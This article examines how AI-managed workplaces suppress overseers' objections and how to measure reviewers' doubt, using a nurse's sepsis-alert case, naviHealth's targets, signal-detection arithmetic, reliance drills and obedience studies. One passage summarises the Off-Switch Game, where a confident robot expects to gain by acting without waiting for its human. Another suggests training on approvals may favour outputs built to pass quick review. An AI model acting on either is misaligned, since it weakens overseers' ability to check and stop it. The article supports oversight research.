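# When an overseer's hesitation is treated as a malfunction: how AI-managed work suppresses objections and how to protect them

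## What an overseer's hesitation is and how it gets treated as a fault

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use it for diagnostic software, employers for hiring tools, and programmers for coding agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An overseer is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's output or actions and who can stop or change them. A reviewer is an overseer who approves or rejects single items, such as one insurance claim or one block of code. Doubting the system's work is part of both jobs. Organisations sometimes come to treat that doubt as a fault in the overseer, but an overseer who has learned not to doubt offers little protection.

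### Adam Hart and the sepsis alert

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the order. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February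 2026, says the objection landed, "at least in the moment, as defiance", and adds that no one was acting in bad faith.

The evidence for all this is thin, because it comes largely from one nurse, whose story ends differently in the two accounts. In an earlier Associated Press account, published in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. Neither account quotes the charge nurse or the physician, or mentions any discipline. The hospital would not comment on a specific case and said it views AI as a support for its teams' judgement. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, lists one report, no exact date and an unknown developer.

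Hart may also have been wrong about the fluids. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* (Jorda, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a trial that had randomly assigned patients to restricted or liberal fluids. Among those on dialysis, 9 of 44 in the restricted group died before going home, against 21 of 45 in the liberal group. That favours Hart, but he was arguing about the first dose, and everyone in the trial had already received at least a litre. Jorda and colleagues also call their results hypothesis-generating only. Evidence in two reviews counts against him. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit* cites several retrospective studies that found no link between fluid strategy and death in such patients, and *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* reports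 much the same for the full standard dose.

The current guideline from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), only "suggests" that dose, at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, based on low-certainty evidence. It also calls for clinicians to consider the individual patient when they choose the volume. By that standard, looking at the catheter and asking whether the dose suited this woman was sound practice, whether or not the fluid would have harmed her.

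### Hesitation, objection, dissent and override

Hesitation is a delay, question or withheld approval by an overseer who has not yet decided that something is wrong. Hart hesitated briefly after seeing the catheter, before he made up his mind about it. An objection is a stated view that an output or action is wrong or should not go ahead, such as Hart's warning about the woman's lungs. Dissent is an objection maintained after someone with authority has ruled against it. Hart's objection became dissent when the charge nurse repeated the order and he still refused. An override is a decision to act against the system's recommendation. Hart's refusal held the fluids back, but it was the physician who changed the treatment.

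The alert only flagged sepsis. The hospital's protocol turned the flag into an order for fluids, and Hart could have agreed that the woman had sepsis while objecting to giving them. An objection to acting on an alert can therefore be sound even when the alert is accurate.

Hesitation is also distinct from error, which is a judgement that does not fit the facts. A person can hesitate over a correct output or approve a wrong one with complete confidence. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people also sometimes override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or their own abilities too much.

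Someone who refuses to work withdraws from a whole task or shift, usually over pay, conditions or danger, whereas Hart declined one step in one patient's care and gave a clinical reason.

Impairment is a loss of the capacity to do the job. Sterz and colleagues give severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances and an active seizure as examples. Whether an overseer is impaired is a separate question from whether the objection is correct, since an exhausted nurse may still be right about a catheter. Impairment tends to show across many tasks, while an objection concerns a particular thing that somebody else can check, as anyone on Hart's shift could have done by looking for the catheter.

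### What an overseer must know and be able to do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The overseer's least demanding job is to take over when the system fails. A harder job is to spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The hardest is to intervene only on the bad outputs, accurately enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. Hesitation matters most in the two harder jobs, because an overseer has little to doubt when a system has visibly stopped.

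The framework divides the work into monitoring and intervention. To monitor, overseers need the relevant information within reach, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, along with an action that is feasible in the time available. Sterz and colleagues reduce the requirements to four:

- causal power, the ability to change what happens;
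- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

By his own account, Hart had the last three. He lacked enough causal power until the physician arrived, because he could refuse to carry out the order himself, but the charge nurse could presumably have given it to someone else.

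Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that make no real difference, for example because the stop button is broken or the workplace disregards the person's actions by default. They do not count an option as fake just because it is unattractive. By that definition, an override is still a real option if using it loses the overseer a promotion, and an auditor who checks only whether the button works could pass a workplace where nobody dares to press it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this with a further design principle that overriding should not harm the overseer's career. All these lists come from theory and from research on older automation. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight of AI "are yet to be understood".

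The best-known way for oversight to fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. People begin to use the output instead of looking for information themselves. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely with a reliable system, because it is then reasonable to pay attention to other things, and doing so can become a habit after a long run without bad consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, though someone simply obeying the protocol would have said the same thing. An overseer who stops to look for other evidence is resisting the bias, so a workplace that penalises stopping makes the bias worse.

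### Two readings of a pause

Whoever is waiting for an overseer can read a pause as information about the case: the overseer may have seen something that the system missed. Or they can read it as a defect in the person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a small mathematical model that shows when each reading makes sense. In the model, a robot has the goal of doing what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human allows or stops it. Let U be the value of the action to the human, and π(U) the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

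Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's uncertainty about U. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out either way. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is the best choice only when the human never errs.

An example with invented numbers shows how the value of waiting for an overseer depends on the robot's confidence. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting for an overseer who judges correctly nine times in ten is worth 6.6. If the robot's confidence that the action is good rises to 99%, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting for the same overseer is worth only 8.88. The robot now expects to do worse by waiting, and whether it is right depends on whether the 99% is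 accurate. The same arithmetic applies to a manager who is very confident in a protocol.

The second reading is sometimes correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Their model also leaves out the harm of waiting, which can be serious in an emergency department. SCCM's guidelines call for treatment of sepsis to begin immediately. Hallie Prescott, their lead author, said in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that patients do better the faster clinicians diagnose and treat them. In an older study of one AI alert system, which the American Medical Association summarised, the first antibiotic order came nearly two hours sooner when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours.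 A charge nurse who knows this can sincerely believe that a colleague's pause is a failing.

But someone who takes the nurse's pause as information looks at the patient, whereas treating it as a defect leads to dealing with the nurse. Looking at the patient is usually quicker and, unlike dealing with the nurse, can show whether the objection was right.

### The names people give to the defect

In the best-documented case, a company treated employees' departures from an algorithm's projections as a performance problem. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. In 2022 it told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and in 2023 within 1%, according to internal documents that the health news outlet Stat obtained, described in an AI Incident Database article.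 On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, and one told Stat that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. Stat's summary of its investigation, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, contrasts the target with the companies' repeated assurance that the algorithm was only a guide. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool for coverage decisions, which it said follow federal criteria and the terms of each member's plan. With a target that narrow, a justified departure counts against a case manager as much as a careless one, so nobody has to address the case manager's reasons.

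Hesitation is also sometimes labeled resistance to technology. In 2023, UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, asked for a formal discussion before the rollout. She told Scientific American she felt that managers saw her and other nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. The nurses had asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. Beebe also doubted that it could give early warning of a hemorrhagic stroke, because the vital signs it measured change late. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital decided against the device, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. This was close to what the nurses had suspected, although the account of how managers saw them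 rests on Beebe's impression.

There is weaker evidence from AI-managed work that an overseer's hesitation gets treated as a training need, fatigue or illness. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that employers track how long overseers take to review, how often they disagree with the system, and whether they catch planted errors. Overseers who miss these errors would get a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people approve too readily, and they treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign of acquiescence. A manager with the same data could mistake slow reviews and frequent questions for tiredness or poor training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the data could end up in performance evaluations, but they did not observe managers misreading objections as fatigue, which is an inference from how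 workplaces behave. The evidence that employers send dissenters for fitness-for-duty examinations, which are medical or psychiatric assessments of whether a person can do the job safely, also comes from older settings.

Most of these labels imply that the overseer lacks one of the four things on Sterz and colleagues' list. Calling objectors untrained implies that they do not know enough, calling them tired or ill implies that they lack self-control, and calling them resistant implies that their intentions do not fit the job. Such claims can be true, and an employer can test them. But even from a true one, the charge nurse would have learned nothing about the patient's kidneys.

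Objections can also become rarer without any manager labelling them a fault. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including approvals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if a tired overseer's quick approvals count as success, training can favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next approval even quicker. They infer this risk from how such training works and report no deployed system in which it has happened.

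### What the record covers

The long record on clinicians, pilots and civil servants includes decades of work on automation in cockpits and control rooms, and research on psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that its members can question or admit error without being punished or humiliated. The record on AI-managed work is recent and thin. Hart's story, Beebe's impression and the naviHealth documents are among its more concrete pieces, and much of the rest is argument about what is likely to happen. A finding from an older setting may well hold for people who supervise AI, but that remains an inference until someone tests it there.

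National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice, Euronews reported. That protection would need limits, because some overseers really are too exhausted, intoxicated or ill to do the job, and patients need someone to notice. The practical question for those who run or audit this kind of work is how to make sure people hear an overseer's doubt and still catch real impairment.

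## Measuring what a reviewer's doubt is worth

An employer who wants to hear doubts, and also to notice when someone can no longer do the job, has to tell useful doubt from poor judgement. Counting how often a reviewer's doubts prove right can be misleading, because when errors are rare, most of a good reviewer's doubts will prove wrong. A manager who relies on that count may discourage pauses that are well worth the delay.

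### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of picking out a faint signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues also use it, describing overseers who gather cues, such as a broken rule or a mismatch with an outside benchmark, until they have enough evidence to step in. A reviewer can raise or lower this threshold of evidence without getting better or worse at telling good outputs from bad. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches more errors but also holds up more good work.

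The calculation needs four quantities:

- the base rate of error, which is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong;
- the hit rate, the share of wrong decisions at which the reviewer hesitates;
- the false-alarm rate, the share of right decisions at which the reviewer hesitates;
- the share of hesitations that prove right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer hesitates at 60% of the wrong ones, which is 12, and at 10% of the right ones, which is 98. Of 110 hesitations, only 12 prove right, or about 11%. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

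share that proves right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The share of hesitations that prove right depends on the AI's error rate as well as on the reviewer, and it depends heavily on the reviewer's threshold for hesitating. A second reviewer might hesitate at 30% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. That gives 6 correct hesitations and about 20 mistaken ones, so 23% prove right. This reviewer scores twice as high as the first but catches half as many errors.

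In fact the two are about equally able. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend scoring reviewers on a standard index of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve. A person who guesses scores zero. Both invented reviewers score about 1.5, and they differ only in how much evidence they want before they pause.

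### When a pause pays for itself

Let p be the share of hesitations that prove right, H the harm from a missed error and c the cost of the check that follows a pause. Every pause costs c, and a proportion p of them avert H. So pausing pays when

p × H > c, or equivalently H > c / p

If a check costs 20 and a missed error costs 5,000, the first reviewer's 110 checks cost 2,200 and prevent 60,000 in losses by catching 12 errors. The checks break even when a missed error costs about 183 (2,200 divided by 12). If errors cost more than that, the reviewer's pauses are worthwhile, even though about nine in ten turn up nothing.

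The same rule applies to the decisions the reviewer let through. If an error does 5,000 in harm and a check costs 20, a check is worth making whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20/5,000, or 0.4%. Of the 890 decisions that went through without a pause, 8 (0.9%) were wrong. Checking all 890 would cost 17,800 and avert 40,000 in harm, so on these figures the reviewer hesitates too little.

This assumes that a check always finds the truth and that waiting does no harm. If checks catch only four errors in five, the harm averted falls by a fifth. Any harm from the delay belongs in c. The stakes also vary by case. Looking for the dialysis catheter in Adam Hart's case would have taken moments, and a patient's lungs were at risk, so even a tiny chance that the doubt was right would have justified looking.

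A department that bears only 3% of the harm from a missed error loses 150, which is less than 183, so it will find the pauses wasteful even though its customers or patients gain from them. Gan and Gan find a similar effect in a simulation of how much human checking skill an organisation chooses to maintain. When its automated checker failed, an organisation that bore all the harm from errors still caught 50% of them, while one that bore 30% of the harm caught 23%.

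### When the AI improves

Now let the AI improve until it makes one error in 1,000 decisions, and leave the reviewer exactly as before.

| | 20 errors in 1,000 | 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitations at wrong decisions | 12 | 0.6 on average |
| Hesitations at right decisions | 98 | 99.9 |
| Share that proves right | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Break-even harm | 183 | 3,350 |

The reviewer's sensitivity is still 1.5, but in more than half of all batches of 1,000 decisions, none of the reviewer's about 100 hesitations will prove right. The reviewer will therefore seem to be malfunctioning to a manager who reads the log.

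Some of the pauses are no longer worth their cost. If a missed error costs 2,000, the pauses used to avert 24,000 in harm at a cost of 2,200, and they now avert 1,200 at a cost of about 2,000. If a missed error costs 5,000, they still avert more harm than they cost, but by a much smaller margin than before. A manager who wants fewer pauses may therefore be right, and can ask reviewers to save them for expensive or irreversible decisions. That changes the job but implies nothing about the reviewer's competence.

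Reviewers may get worse over time, however. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in several centres. After the centres introduced AI-assisted detection, the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without AI. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

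If the hypothetical reviewer's hit rate fell from 60% to 40%, the break-even harm would rise to about 5,000, and the pauses would no longer be worthwhile even for the costly errors. The share of pauses that prove right would fall only from 0.6% to 0.4%, a change far too small to notice in a log. An employer would have to measure the hit rate directly to detect the drop.

### Planted errors and reliance drills

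A planted error is a known mistake put into the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Many audits use checklists instead, which are much cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which cover items such as whether a stop button exists, with tests of whether overseers catch bad outputs. An arrangement can pass a checklist even if its overseers catch nothing. Tests cost money and require expertise, their results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them.

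Asking reviewers how well they are doing can't replace measuring their performance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

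Gan and Gan suggest planting errors where natural ones are too rare, using otherwise verified cases that the reviewer has not seen. The tester needs to score the clean cases as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. Gan and Gan also propose testing reviewers with and without their automated aid. In their example, reviewers who catch 50% of errors unaided should catch 91% with a good checker, at the same 5% false-alarm rate. If reviewers fall well short, the checker may be duplicating what they already know, or they may be deferring to it.

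A test with planted errors measures only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every tool missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes could not have revealed this weakness, though people may have different ones. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

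A reliance drill plants an error in live work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) define it as deliberately worsening an AI system's output to test whether people follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. They compare it to the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. In their main example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical mistake. The email system blocks sending during the drill, so a missed mistake harms nobody.

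Preparing a drill carefully matters more than the deception itself. Investigators first choose a kind of mistake to introduce that is neither obvious nor trivial, then weigh realism against risk. Some doctors might have the right to suspend drills during an emergency, and Hunter and colleagues would allow drills in settings such as nuclear command only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the investigators check for accidental harm and explain the drill to the participants. Anyone who fails first gets a simple warning, and gets training only if they keep failing.

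Hunter and colleagues only propose all this. They outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they did not run it. They also worry that staff will become anxious or start distrusting good advice. The drill as they define it would not detect that distrust, because anyone who rejects every AI draft passes. Including drafts without errors and counting how many of them staff reject would fix this.

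The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) recommends much the same test, which it calls mystery shopping. An organisation repeatedly slips in misleading data or outputs and checks whether its assessors object. The document also suggests having assessors make some decisions without the algorithm. It was a consultation draft for guidelines that Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced in July 2025.

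### How many cases a test needs

A hit rate from a handful of planted errors is close to worthless. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 60%, with an interval of 39–81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to 50–70%. The next table shows how many errors a test needs when the true hit rate is around 60%, and how many ordinary decisions an auditor would have to re-examine to find that many naturally occurring errors.

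| Margin | Errors needed | Decisions, at 20 errors in 1,000 | Decisions, at 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 20 points | 24 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| ± 10 points | 93 | 4,650 | 93,000 |
| ± 5 points | 369 | 18,450 | 369,000 |

Once the AI is good, planting errors is the only practical way to measure a hit rate, but it is slow if the errors are as sparse as Hunter and colleagues suggest. A doctor who handles 50 emails a working day would meet one drill a month and need almost eight years to reach 93 drills. A hundred doctors together would reach that number in a month, so drills can be used to measure a department much sooner than a person. Planting errors more often would shorten the wait, but people who meet an error every ten minutes may check more carefully than they normally do.

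The number of clean cases matters just as much. Gan and Gan calculate that for reviewers who catch half the errors and raise false alarms 5% of the time, a test with 100 flawed cases and 100 clean ones gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16. In the smaller test, the invented reviewer's d′ of 1.5 would measure roughly 1 to 2. That is precise enough to show that the reviewer is doing much better than guessing, but not to detect a small decline.

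Detecting a change takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a hit rate has fallen from 60% to 50%, a tester needs about 385 planted errors before the fall and about 385 after it.

Sometimes a rough figure is enough. In the first example, 12 of 110 hesitations proved right, with an interval from about 5% to 17%. Even at the bottom of that range, the break-even harm is only around 390. If a missed error costs 5,000, the employer already knows the pauses are worthwhile and can stop measuring. The simple formula is unreliable for very small counts, so an exact or Wilson interval, which most statistics packages provide, is safer.

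### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

An organisation's records usually show what happened after a reviewer hesitated, but rarely what happened after an approval, because nobody rechecked the work. In the first example, the log would contain the 12 errors caught and nothing about the 8 that got through.

A later audit can fill the gap if it randomly samples both approvals and overrides, and if the auditor judges each case without knowing what the reviewer did. Both need auditing because reviewers sometimes approve incorrect outputs and overturn correct ones. If an auditor re-examines 300 approvals and finds 3 errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the auditor finds none, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so 300 approvals without an error show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably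 below 0.1% would take 3,000 approvals without an error.

Auditing only the overrides would also make agreement the safe choice for reviewers, since nobody ever asks them to defend an approval.

### Override rate and review time

Override rates and review times take almost no effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the rate at which assessors reject an algorithm's outcome as a starting point for further investigation. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain that it can only be a starting point because approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording each rejection with the operator's reasons.

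Recording hesitations separately from overrides helps show whether a reviewer has changed. In the worked example, suppose every check that confirms an error leads to an override. When the AI improves from 20 errors in 1,000 to one, overrides fall from 12 to fewer than one, although the reviewer has not changed. Hesitations fall only from 110 to about 100, because nearly all of them were already false alarms. A sharp drop in overrides is therefore expected when the AI improves, but a sharp drop in hesitations suggests that the reviewer has changed, perhaps by sensibly raising the threshold for doubt or by no longer looking. Planted errors can help distinguish these two explanations.

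Review time is also ambiguous. The average may fall because of practice or inattention, and rise because of fatigue or harder cases. The Dutch authority suggests going through the process several times with assessors, using synthetic data if necessary, to estimate how long a decision normally takes. Approvals that take a small fraction of that time deserve a closer look. Long reviews are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* carried out checks and still missed the defects.

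### How measurement can suppress the doubt it is meant to measure

Agreement with the AI is the worst way to score a reviewer. In the first example, someone who approves everything agrees with the system every time and is right in 980 cases out of 1,000. If each hesitation counts as a vote against the output, the careful reviewer is right in only 894. Yet approving everything lets through 100,000 in harm, while the careful reviewer's misses and checks together cost 42,200. NaviHealth's 1% target for its case managers was this kind of agreement score. Software that estimated its overseer's error rate from disagreements alone would have the same flaw.

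A workplace can create the same incentive without any formal score. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. The system would prove right in 98 of the invented reviewer's 110 hesitations, and anyone who has to answer for each of those will soon stop hesitating. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.

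The best-documented case comes from Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles that staff could correct. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes research there by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska. Staff learned from the handbook that the system recorded any change they made. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them against making corrections, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. This was part of the reason staff rarely went against the algorithm, and no punishment was needed. They were using a profiling tool rather than supervising AI agents, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to the older software.

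Reviewers may game other measures once pay or promotion depends on them. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the hit rate can reject nearly everything, and one rewarded for a high share of correct doubts can object only when certain. If review time counts, a reviewer can leave a case open without working on it. These are predictions from the incentives, not findings about AI reviewers. Hunter and colleagues also foresee staff avoiding the drills by switching to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Scoring hits and false alarms together prevents the crudest tricks, though a reviewer can still learn to recognise the planted cases.

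The hardest problem is how to handle data on named people. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring assessors can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly, and says that how an organisation conducts and explains the monitoring can help prevent this. It says assessors should not be punished for mistakes, but also that incorrect decisions may have consequences. An employer has to accept some of that tension, because never looking at individual results would hide real impairment.

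Individual scores vary a lot by chance, which is a good reason to keep them out of disciplinary files. If ten reviewers all have a true hit rate of 60% and each is given 20 planted errors, the best will typically score in the high seventies and the worst in the low forties by chance alone. A manager who disciplines the lowest scorer is punishing someone for bad luck, and the other nine will learn to distrust drills. It is safer to report results for the team and to promise in advance that a low individual score leads only to a longer test, with 100 or more planted errors and at least as many clean cases. A reviewer who does badly on the longer test may well need help, and the employer will have found this out without counting any real objection against them.

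## Finding out whether people are keeping doubts to themselves

A reviewer who approves a planted error may have missed it, or may have noticed something odd and said nothing. The log and the test score look the same either way. A reviewer who missed the error may need more time or better training, but more practice at spotting errors will do little for one who saw it and kept quiet.

Most of what researchers know about this kind of silence comes from hospitals. They call its opposite "speaking up", which means raising a safety concern with someone who can act on it, often someone more senior. But Kane, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System*, found that only 43 of 294 articles on the subject defined the term, so two studies of speaking up may be measuring different things.

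### Why a better team may report more errors

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, examined drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the well-led units to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their leaders and teamwork highest had higher rates of detected errors. Interviews and observation on the wards suggested that nurses in those units talked about their mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them because they expected blame. Eight units are too few to confirm this explanation, and some of the well-led ones may really have made more errors.

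In 1999 Edmondson published a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss mistakes, and teams that did so performed better. She measured psychological safety with seven statements that team members rate on a seven-point scale. Four of them are:

- If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you.
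- Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues.
- It is safe to take a risk on this team.
- It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help.

The researcher reverses the scores on the negative statements, so that a higher number always means more safety, and then averages the answers across the team. This average can hide the person who matters most. If nine members score 6 and one scores 1, the team still averages 5.5, which looks healthy.

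Another difficulty, raised in *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025), is that nobody knows which team people have in mind when they answer a survey. An overseer of an AI system might think of the other reviewers, the managers who set the targets or the engineers who run the system, and might feel safe with only one of these groups. A survey should name the group it is asking about.

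### Why few reports can mean either safety or fear

The number of reports depends on two things at once:

reports = errors × share of errors that staff report

Suppose one team makes 40 errors and reports 30% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 90%. The first team files 12 reports and the second files 18. A manager who assumes that fewer reports mean fewer errors will prefer the first team, even though it makes twice as many errors and leaves most of them unreported.

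A random audit can separate how often errors occur from how often staff report them. If it finds 25 errors and staff had already reported 10 of them, the team reports about 40% of its errors. That estimate is fair only if staff could have noticed the errors the auditor found.

Hospital studies show that raw counts of reports are hard to interpret. Montgomery and colleagues describe research in radiation oncology in which physicians had the highest psychological safety but used the incident reporting system less than other professions did. In a study of 318 hospital employees, groups with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, perhaps because they talked about mistakes and made fewer of them. After heart surgery teams received teamwork training, errors fell but reporting did not rise significantly, and the researchers speculated that staff had begun to sort out minor errors among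 themselves. Similarly, a reviewer of AI outputs who is not afraid to object may leave no objection in the log because they corrected the bad draft themselves.

### Experiments on obeying a doubtful order

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would obey a doctor's order that they had good reason to refuse. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label set a daily maximum of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules did not allow telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped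 each nurse before any patient received one.

Fear of the doctor explains only part of this. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Nurses also said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when someone refused. Embarrassment may have shaped these explanations.

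Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of them were students and none had a doctor on the telephone, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the gap between what people say and what they do. Still, it is a reason not to treat overseers' claims that they would stop a dangerous action as evidence that they would.

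Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only 2 prepared to give it. The other 16 all tried to check the order, according to the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog. Both samples were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for compliance is about 78% to 99% in Hofling's study and 3% to 33% in Rank and Jacobson's.

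| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor nobody had met | The name of a doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented and unfamiliar | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult |
| Went along with the order | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. Their result fits the idea that people question an order when they know enough to judge it and have someone to ask. A reviewer working alone on AI output that is hard to inspect, with urgent work waiting, is more like Hofling's nurses than Rank and Jacobson's. This is an analogy, since neither experiment involved a machine.

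Later simulations produced results in between. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study in which an accomplice of the researchers played a senior physician and gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams a wrong drug order. Half of the teams followed it, and teams were more likely to do so when the accomplice behaved more hierarchically.

Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, placed 59 paramedic and respiratory therapy students beside an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. About two weeks earlier, the students had practised speaking up in a similar emergency. Simply Psychology reports that 38 challenged the doctor directly and 21 did not. The study did not count questions or suggestions as challenges, because a senior person can easily brush them aside. Some of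 the 21 may therefore have expressed doubt in those ways, and an AI workflow that records only formal rejections would also miss such doubts.

### What makes clinicians hold back

The broadest recent map of the reasons comes from Delft, where van Dongen, Guldenmund and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of influencing factors of speaking-up behaviour in hospitals*, reviewed 45 articles. They sorted the factors into four categories, and many articles dealt with more than one:

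- individual factors, in 29 articles (64%);
- organisational factors, in 26 (58%);
- relational factors, in 21 (47%);
- contextual factors, in 19 (42%).

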